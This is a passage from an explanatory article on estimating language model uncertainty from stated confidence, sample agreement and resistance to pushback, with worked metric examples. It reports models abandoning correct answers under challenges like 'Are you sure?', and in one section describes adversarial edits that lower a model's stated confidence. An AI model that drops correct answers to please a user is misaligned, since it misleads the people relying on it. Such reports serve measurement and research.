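# Resistance to Pushback, Agreement Across Samples and Stated Confidence as Signals of Language Model Uncertainty

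## What are the three signals, and how is a good one recognised?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Some of its answers to factual questions are wrong, but a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a score that tracks how likely it is to be correct. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) mentions several ways a system can act on such a score, including withholding the answer, checking it by outside means, sending the question to a stronger model and passing the case to a human expert.

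### One question, three readings

Suppose a user asks a model what year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and the model answers 1494. This is correct, but nothing in the reply proves it. There are three simple ways to test the answer without looking inside the model (the readings below are invented).

Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the model's output that expresses how likely its answer is to be correct. For example, if the user asks for a percentage along with the answer, the model might write "90%". Someone has to map a phrase to a number before comparing it with anything. Wang and Zhang give the example of turning "I am not very sure" into 0.3.

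The user could also put the question to the model five times, each time in a fresh conversation. Say four replies give 1494 and one gives 1493, the year of the papal decrees that the treaty revised. Sample agreement is the degree to which independently generated answers to the same question coincide, and its simplest form is the majority's share of the vote, here 4/5 or 0.8. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it for $K$ samples with answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and majority answer $\hat{a}$ as

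$$SC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a sample that matches the majority and 0 for any other. If each sample also carries a stated confidence, they average the percentages attached to the majority answer, so the same five calls can yield both signals. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, use the whole split rather than the majority's share. They compute the entropy $H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the fraction of samples that give answer $a$. It is 0 when all samples agree and 0.72 bits for a four-to-one vote. With answers in free prose, somebody first has to decide which wordings mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, one variant, gives that job to a second model and groups two answers together when each implies the other.

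Or the user could stay in the original conversation and type "Are you sure?" Suppose the model apologises and changes its answer to 1493. A follow-up that doubts, contradicts or argues against the answer is a challenge, and a change in the final answer is a flip. Resistance to pushback is the degree to which a model keeps its answer after a challenge in the same conversation. A single challenge shows only whether the answer held or flipped, but replaying the exchange many times gives the share of replays in which the answer held. As a control, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replay the same transcript with the challenge deleted, ask for the answer again, and subtract that flip rate from the flip rate under challenge. Without the subtraction, a model that changes its answer whenever it is asked again would appear to be yielding to the user.

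For one correct answer, the model's stated confidence is 90%, agreement across samples is 0.8, and the answer flips under pushback. Stated confidence tends to be too high, samples can agree on a wrong answer, and a flip may reflect a tendency to defer to the user more than uncertainty about the answer.

### Sampling, temperature and closed models

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting, $T$, sharpens or flattens the probabilities, in effect by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the next token would complete "1494" with probability 0.8 and "1493" with probability 0.2. At 0.5 the probabilities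 become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at 0.1 the odds against 1493 are roughly a million to one. Five samples drawn at 0.1 would almost always agree, so their agreement would carry very little information. Wang and Zhang therefore use a temperature of 1.0 when they need repeated samples and 0.1 when they need one nearly deterministic answer. Users of a closed model may not be able to choose the temperature. For example, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets it to a non-default value, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*.

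Stated confidence, sample agreement and resistance to pushback need only the model's text, so anyone who can send the model a message can compute them. Without control of the temperature, though, the samples come from whatever distribution the provider serves. Token probabilities are another possible signal, but providers often do not release them. The two reasoning models (models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer) tested in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, expose none. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although one participant did get some back from GPT-5.1. Even when token probabilities are available, they need interpreting, because Guo and colleagues point out that the length of the prompt and output and the syntax of the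 answer can all skew them.

### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

A model can be uncertain because it lacks a fact. This is epistemic uncertainty, and in principle more training or a search tool would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the task instead. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which a model can't settle, however much it knows, until somebody says which championship. When a model lacks a fact, it can hedge or look the fact up, but when the question is ambiguous, it should ask for clarification or not answer.

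None of the three signals separates the two kinds of uncertainty on its own. *Why Don't You Know?* tests this for stated confidence and several measures of agreement, using 539 matched triplets of questions. Each triplet has one version with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one without the context needed to answer it. The paper scores each method by how well it picks out bad answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to rejecting at random and 1 to rejecting every bad answer first. Averaged over five models, stated confidence scored 0.61 and a plain consistency measure 0.51 on the single-answer questions. The scores fell to 0.26 and 0.39 on questions with several acceptable answers, and to 0.42 and 0.36 on a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions.

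Agreement looks too low when a question has several acceptable answers, because the samples differ even though each may be right. It looks too high when the question is ambiguous, because the models nearly always picked one reading and kept to it. If the user above had asked only "In what year was the treaty signed?", a model might have assumed the Treaty of Versailles and answered 1919 in all five samples. The five models are older, and include GPT-4.1, but a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline.

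### Ranking, calibration and a worked example

A signal can be good in two ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely each confidence value matches the accuracy of the answers given that value, so about 80% of the answers marked 80% should be correct. Ten hypothetical answers, sorted by stated confidence, show how to measure both.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
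|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (%) | 99 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Outcome | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes this as how often you would win a bet that the right answer has the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. A outscores all four wrong answers. B outscores three and ties with C, for 3.5. D and E outscore three each, and G and H two each. The total is 17.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.73.

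In selective answering, the system answers only when the signal passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. With no threshold, it gives all ten answers and the error rate is 40%. A threshold of 70% keeps eight answers, two of them wrong, so the error rate is 25% at 80% coverage. A threshold of 85% keeps five answers, one of them wrong, so the error rate is 20% at 50% coverage. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate of the retained answers against coverage, and the area under it (AURC, lower is better) summarises the curve in one number (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026).

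When answers have the same score, the error rate can depend on the order in which the software lists them. At 20% coverage, the system would keep A and either B or C, which are tied, so the error rate would be 0 or 50%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) averages over all orderings of the tied answers, which gives 25%. Ties are common with sample agreement, because five samples allow only a handful of values, and with resistance to a single challenge, which allows only two.

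For calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

The ten answers have a mean confidence of about 80% and an accuracy of 60%, so the model is overconfident. The ECE depends on the bins. It is 0.31 with bins ten points wide and 0.20 with only two bins, split at 80%. Ten answers are far too few for this measure (Wang and Zhang use ten bins on 500 questions per dataset), but the choice of bins also affects the ECE in larger samples. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The model scores 0.234. Giving every answer a confidence of 60% would score 0.240,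 which is only slightly worse, because the model's overconfidence cancels most of the gain from its ranking of the answers. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into a calibration term, a resolution term (how far the signal sorts answers into groups of different accuracy) and a term for the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves.

That flat 60% is also the standard example of a signal that is well calibrated but ranks answers poorly. Exactly 60% of the answers are right, so the ECE is 0. But every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can remove the errors without also removing the right answers. A signal can also rank well and be poorly calibrated. If the six right answers get 99% and the four wrong ones get 98%, the AUROC is 1, and a threshold between the two values removes all the errors and keeps all the right answers. But the ECE is 0.39, and every answer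 given 98% confidence is wrong.

Bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ranking. A developer can use answers already marked right or wrong to fit a curve that maps the old scores to better calibrated ones. If the curve never falls, it cannot reverse the order of two answers. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), a correction of this kind cut the ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 but barely changed the AURC, which went from 0.079 to 0.076.

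Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration should count for more. Del and colleagues judge signals only by AUROC, which measures ranking, arguing that models often state their confidence on a distorted scale and that agreement among a few samples is a coarse fraction rather than a probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) favours calibration, calling ranking less interpretable and less useful for deployment. Calibration matters when a person reads the number, because "90%" should mean a 90% chance of being correct, but a system mainly needs the right ranking if its developer can set the threshold using labelled examples. Ranking is the fairer test for comparing the three signals, because whether a model held its answer under a single challenge has no natural interpretation as a probability.

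### Scoring answers and scoring models

Everything so far treats a signal as a property of one answer from one model. Research on confidence usually does the same, and *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) observes that the common test of a confidence signal is whether it predicts the model's own correctness. Research on pushback mostly reports a score for the whole model. Huang and Zhang describe one flip rate per model as the standard measurement, and object that it counts corrections and capitulations alike. Two separate rates avoid this problem. The cave rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after a challenge, and the correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. Both rates still describe the whole model, as does the finding in *Who Flips?* (2026) that seven frontier models differ greatly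 in how often they abandon correct answers even where their accuracy is similar. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how strongly a model supports its answer over several mild challenges, which gives more detail than recording whether the answer flips, but it also reports one average effect per model and dataset.

Such scores help a buyer choose between models, but they don't show which of a model's answers to doubt. If a model changes 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones when challenged, it is unstable, but a change is no evidence that the original answer was wrong.

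In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They followed each first answer separately with "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for a confidence from 1 to 100. Their robustness score awards one point for a right first answer and one for a right second answer, so it is the average of the two accuracies. A model that changes ten right answers to wrong ones and ten wrong answers to right ones gets the same score as if it had changed nothing. Computing the score also requires an answer key, which a system does not have for a new question.

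Their counts come closer to what such a system needs. GPT-5.2 first got 133 of the 200 questions right. After "Are you sure?", it changed 72 of those answers to wrong ones and corrected 6 of the 67 it had got wrong. Working out how well a flip marks an error also requires the number of wrong answers that changed to a different wrong answer, which Saadat and Nemzer do not give in their results. For a signal with two values, the AUROC is the average of the share of right answers that hold (61 of 133 here) and the share of wrong answers that flip. If only the 6 corrected answers flipped among the wrong ones, the AUROC is 0.27, and a flip suggests the first answer was right. If all 67 flipped, it is 0.73, and a flip is about as good a warning as the stated confidence in the table above.

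## How reliable is a model's stated confidence?

The model gave the "90%" in the Tordesillas example when asked for an answer and a percentage together. Developers can ask for a model's confidence in several other ways, and the reliability of the number depends a good deal on how they ask.

### Ways of asking

Much of current practice goes back to two papers from 2022. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, showed a model arithmetic problems, each with an answer and a line such as "Confidence: 19%", and had it complete the line for a new problem. They also trained models to state confidence in words. Labels from "lowest" to "highest" worked very slightly worse than arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", so the words' ordinary meaning gave the model no advantage. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead showed the model a proposed answer,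 asked whether it was true, and used the probability it gave the word "True" as its confidence.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared these and other methods on chat models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5 on 1,000 science exam questions. The example replies to the treaty question are invented. They describe an ECE based on squared gaps, so the ECE values are comparable only within the table. Selective accuracy is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, and higher is better.

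| Way of asking | Possible reply | ECE | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "1494, 90%" | 0.234 | 0.744 |
| Rating in a second turn | "1494", then "90%" | 0.340 | 0.677 |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | "1494: 85%, 1493: 10%, …" | 0.065 | 0.763 |
| Hedging phrase, converted with a survey | "1494, almost certain" | 0.166 | 0.703 |
| Hedging phrase, converted with measured accuracy | "1494, almost certain" | 0.064 | 0.674 |
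| Probability of "True" | "True" | 0.312 | 0.677 |
| Share of ten samples that agree | "1494" | 0.256 | 0.752 |

Asking the model for four guesses made the biggest difference. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident once they consider alternatives. Asking for a confidence rating separately worked worse than asking for it with the answer, at least when the model made only one guess. Hedging phrases such as "likely" can be converted to probabilities using either a survey of what 123 people mean by them or the model's measured accuracy when it used each phrase on questions already marked. The second method gave much better calibration, but also the lowest selective accuracy in the table.

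When a model gives several guesses with a probability for each, the probabilities can add up to more than 100%. It can give 90% to 1494 and 40% to 1493, for example. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, therefore told models to list all the possible answers with probabilities that add up to 100%. For open-ended questions, models assigned any remaining probability to "None of the above". On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's ECE fell from 0.263 with a single confidence number to 0.178 with two guesses and 0.136 with a full distribution. Its AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.734 and then 0.760.

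Most of the gain in calibration seems to come from the sum requirement. When Wang, Ma and Liu dropped it, the ECE rose to 0.223. When they then rescaled the numbers arithmetically, the ECE fell to 0.109, lower than when the model had to meet the requirement itself. But on open-ended questions, rescaling lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.674. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that the original method gave the small model Qwen3-4B a worse ECE and Brier score than asking for a single number did on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. This may be because a model can't easily list the plausible answers to such a problem, a difficulty that Wang, Ma and Liu acknowledge.

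### Printed numbers and token probabilities

Stated confidence differs from the probabilities inside the model, though the two are easy to confuse. A probability of 0.8 for the token "1494" concerns only the next piece of text, and it would be lower if the model might equally well have begun with "In 1494" or "The year was". A developer could also show the model the question and the answer "1494", ask whether the answer is true, and find that "True" has a probability of 0.7. This score concerns the answer itself, but the model doesn't state it, so the developer has to read it from token probabilities or estimate it by asking many times.

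Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in its reply, such as "90%". The digits of "90" also have token probabilities, but a probability of 0.4 only means that the model would write "90" in 40% of its replies.

A model's stated confidence is generated text, so it can reflect habits of writing. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. This can't fully explain stated confidence, because Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* that the model forms a representation of confidence while it is answering, before anyone has asked for a rating, and later retrieves it. This representation also contains information that the token probabilities lack.

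However, a model's stated confidence leaves out much of the information in its internal activations about whether an answer is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fitted simple classifiers to the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, as it answered trivia questions. The best classifier separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.837, while the model's stated percentage had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance.

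### How far confidence exceeds accuracy

The largest gaps recorded here between stated confidence and accuracy come from small models on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, asking for their confidence in a follow-up message. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, the five main models got 16% to 29% right, and their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Gemma 3 4B had the widest gap, with about 16% accuracy and about 94% mean confidence.

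On the same questions, stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than the token probabilities, so the models stated high confidence even where their token probabilities were spread over several options. On four easier benchmarks, the ECE of stated confidence was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than that of the token probabilities.

Asking for confidence as a percentage instead of a decimal left all five models overconfident on MMLU-Pro and shifted four of them by less than 0.10. But with one paraphrase of the question prompt, Mistral-7B almost stopped giving a readable number on three of the five benchmarks, a failure that a developer would miss by averaging only the readable replies. On SST-2, which involves labeling film-review sentences as positive or negative, software could extract a confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies.

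Larger models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) gave 200 four-option questions to 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

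A good Brier score partly reflects accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Only the improvement from 0.143 to 0.103 comes from varying its confidence between questions. Not all models were overconfident, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% although their guesses were right more often than that. One person wrote all 200 questions, so the exact ranking of the models deserves little weight. The spread between them matters more, because it means a developer has to measure the gap between stated confidence and accuracy for the model and task at hand.

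### Few values, and what the digits add

When models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they mostly use a few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on three sets of questions and found that each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. Its overall accuracy was 78%, so an answer marked 100 was hardly more likely to be right than its average answer.

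That is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for the same model. If two-thirds of the answers tie at the top value and are no more accurate than the rest, the AUROC of the pooled answers can't exceed about 0.57. Their figures are averages over three datasets, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

The confidence of every model tested separated right from wrong answers more efficiently on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100, but the improvement was small. On a measure where 1 means that the confidence captures all the information behind the answers, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale of 0 to 5 was too coarse. On a scale of 60 to 100, the models' ratings stayed near the top.

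Clustering limits selective answering because a rejection threshold can only separate confidence values that the model uses. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values across the whole SST-2 dataset, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of cases gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required moving to the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

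Their remedy is to use the probabilities of the digits, and not just the digits that the model happens to print:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d).$$

Suppose the model prints "95" for two answers. For one answer, the first digit was 9 with probability 0.98 and 8 with probability 0.02. For the other, the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3. If the second digit is certain to be 5, weighting each possible digit by its probability gives scores of 94.8 and 92. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation. On SST-2, the method gave at least 630 distinct values, and the system reached 98% accuracy after rejecting 28.1% of the cases.

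The saving of 11.6 percentage points depends on the target. For a target of 97.9%, a developer using the plain numbers would have had to reject only 23.6%. Over four datasets, the digit probabilities raised the average AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670 and left the ECE almost unchanged. So the method mostly offers finer thresholds and only slightly improves the ranking. It also needs access to token probabilities.

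### Attacks on the number

A third party can also change a model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, made small changes to questions, such as typing errors and synonyms, and separately searched for text that lowers confidence when added to the instructions. The attacks cut average confidence by up to 30%. They often changed the answers too, and in some settings they changed every answer that had been right. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried were useless or made things worse.

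The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with checks on two larger models of the same period, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question. The attacks also aimed only to lower confidence, which would overload reviewers in a system that escalates doubtful cases to them. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to get through would need to raise confidence, and these experiments do not show how easy that is.

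### Training models to report better

If the information exists inside the model but does not reach the printed number, training might help. The difficulty is what to use as the target, since nobody knows the true probability that a given answer is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans used the model's average accuracy on similar questions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the problem by using only the mark for each answer, with $y = 1$ for right and $y = 0$ for wrong. Their method reads the probability $q_i$ that the model assigns to each confidence level $i$ from 0 to $N$, and adjusts the model to reduce

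$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

The loss is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it drew its stated confidence from the probabilities it assigns to each confidence level. If the answer is wrong and the model would print 90% with probability 0.7 and 50% with probability 0.3, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.64. Moving all the probability to 50% would reduce it to 0.25. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to its true chance of being right. The digit probabilities of a perfectly trained model would therefore add no information to the confidence it prints.

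Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions that require several steps of reasoning, and tested them on five datasets. The average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral. The average AUROC rose from between 0.52 and 0.62 to between 0.67 and 0.69. The models became much less overconfident, but their confidence was still a mediocre guide to which answers were wrong. The trained Llama also rated the answers of a closed model, GPT-4o, slightly better than GPT-4o rated its own (an AUROC of 0.628 against 0.595).

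Overconfidence is also a problem in reasoning models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three of these models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high confidence. Developers often try to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. One common reward is $z - (c - z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.09 at 30%.

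The incentive is right, but the model rarely encounters it. In a simplified setting with a fixed list of confidence values, the push on value $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's raw score for the value, $\pi_i$ the probability of printing it, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward over all values. If the model prints 30% once in a thousand replies, the push towards 30% is tiny, even on a question where 30% would be exactly right. This fits what happened in practice. After such training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

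The proposed fix is to train the model on examples beforehand so that it learns to state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues sample 50 replies per question and set each reply's target confidence to the average of the question's success rate and the reply's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the target is 0.8 for a right reply and 0.3 for a wrong one. Each target value appears equally often in the training set, and the model learns the reasoning only from right replies.

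On eight mathematics benchmarks, the original model had an AUROC of 0.719 and an ECE of 0.344. Reinforcement learning with the reward above raised the AUROC to 0.824 and lowered the ECE to 0.145, and the extra round brought them to 0.863 and 0.086. On eight benchmarks from other fields, the final AUROC was 0.713, so much of the ability to pick out errors is specific to the kind of problem in the training set. The format also mattered, as a model trained to answer "low", "medium" or "high" reached an AUROC of only 0.796 on the mathematics problems.

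Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence that reflected how often it answered correctly across ten samples. Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, counted how many were right, and converted the count into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right. This failed because nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to state high confidence every time, and the AUROC of its stated confidence dropped from 0.554 to 0.509.

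Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which was not part of the registered plan. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model, trained with the same targets shuffled among the questions, stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from matching the targets to the right questions. But the trained model gave almost no confidence values except 5% and 95%, and these were far too extreme, since 22.3% of the answers marked 5% and 77.1% of those marked 95% were right. Its accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. A single exploratory run on one small model is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can't learn to express doubt from examples that contain none.

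Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves, and concludes that the single reply keeps about three-quarters of the signal. Cacioli gives no formula for the 0.999, but explains it by the number of *correct* answers among the ten: if the model always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, any given attempt will almost always have the same result. If that count is the score, computing it requires the answer key. A deployed system can count only how many samples agree with each other, and ten samples that all give the same wrong year for the treaty agree perfectly even though none is correct.

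## What does agreement across samples reveal, and what does it hide?

To measure sample agreement, a system sends the same question $K$ times in separate conversations and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then computes the vote share, the entropy or both from the group sizes.

### From five answers to a score

The table shows three possible results of asking five times for the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas (the votes are invented).

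| Votes | Answers | Vote share | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1494 five times | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 1494 four times, 1493 once | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2–2–1 | 1494 twice, 1493 twice, 1492 once | 0.4 | 1.52 |

For the 4–1 vote, the entropy is $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2$, or 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. For the 2–2–1 vote, each pair contributes 0.53 and the single answer 0.46, for a total of 1.52 bits. Two answers tie for first in that vote, so the system also needs a rule for breaking ties.

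The vote share measures how many samples support a particular answer, while the entropy measures how much the samples vary overall. The difference matters when the user sees an answer from outside the vote, as in the tests by Wang and Zhang, who score an answer from a separate run at low temperature. Suppose that run gives 1493, while four of the five samples give 1494 and one gives 1493. Only one sample in five supports the answer shown, but the entropy is 0.72, the same as if the run had given 1494.

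Five samples can split in only seven ways, so entropy can take only seven values and the vote share of the most common answer only five. Ten samples can split in 42 ways, but every unanimous vote still has an entropy of zero and a vote share of 100%, so no threshold on either measure can separate the wrong unanimous answers from the correct ones.

With a small $K$, unanimity is also partly luck. If a model gives 1494 in 80% of its replies and 1493 in the rest, five samples will all be 1494 about 33% of the time, ten samples 11% and fifteen samples 4%. Wang and Zhang found that the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with the number of samples, each of which requires another call. But extra samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer, so if its most frequent answer is wrong, they will still favour that answer.

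A lower temperature also makes unanimity more likely. At 0.5, five samples from the same model would all say 1494 about 74% of the time, up from 33%. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) found that higher temperatures made samples more varied but less accurate, and that entropy predicted errors best at 0.5. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used a temperature of 1 and did not find its method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings. Either value can work, but a threshold chosen at one temperature may not suit another.

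### Grouping answers by meaning

Software can group years by comparing digits. Free text is harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94 (with natural logarithms, so the figure is not in bits). Merging the two versions of Paris leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.33. The lower figure is the semantic entropy,

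$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $s$ an answer and $c$ a group of answers with the same meaning.

A second model checks whether each new answer and one member of each existing group imply each other. An answer that matches no group starts a new one. The second model also receives the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and so cannot imply anything.

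Kuhn and colleagues calculated $p(s \mid x)$ from token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version, which replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the fraction of samples in each group, as in the table of votes above. This version requires only the text of the answers and performed about as well as the original.

A model is more likely to be wrong when its sampled answers differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per trivia question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and found an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.83, and simply counting the meanings reached 0.79. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Those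 models are now old, but Wang and Zhang got a similar average of 0.761 with only five samples from four newer models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Comparing samples of longer texts takes extra steps, because one biography of a person may cover their career and another their family. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and used software to split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote questions that the claim would answer, then answered each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the method's mistakes came from badly targeted questions.

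### How the grouping goes wrong

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand and found that the second model judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% of the time on questions about a passage. One kind of mistake is to separate answers that belong together. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

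For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which matches two answers if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This would keep the date and the year together. However, "1494" would match both "7 June 1494" and "2 July 1494", which contradict each other. If "1494" came first, all three would be grouped together, so the entropy would depend on the order of the answers.

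Other methods compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of testing for implication. Two sentences that differ only in the year can have almost identical embeddings, and Wang and Zhang suggest that this is why the two embedding methods in their test did slightly worse (average AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.771) than the four best methods based on implication (about 0.78). Those four score how strongly one answer implies another on a graded scale, so a partial match still counts. Semantic entropy also relies on implication but scored lower than all six. The gaps are small, and the choice of grouping method probably matters less than the errors that no grouping can reveal.

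### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples. They say it does not cover systematic errors, such as misconceptions a model learned from its training data. A wrong answer that the model repeats across samples is called a self-consistent error.

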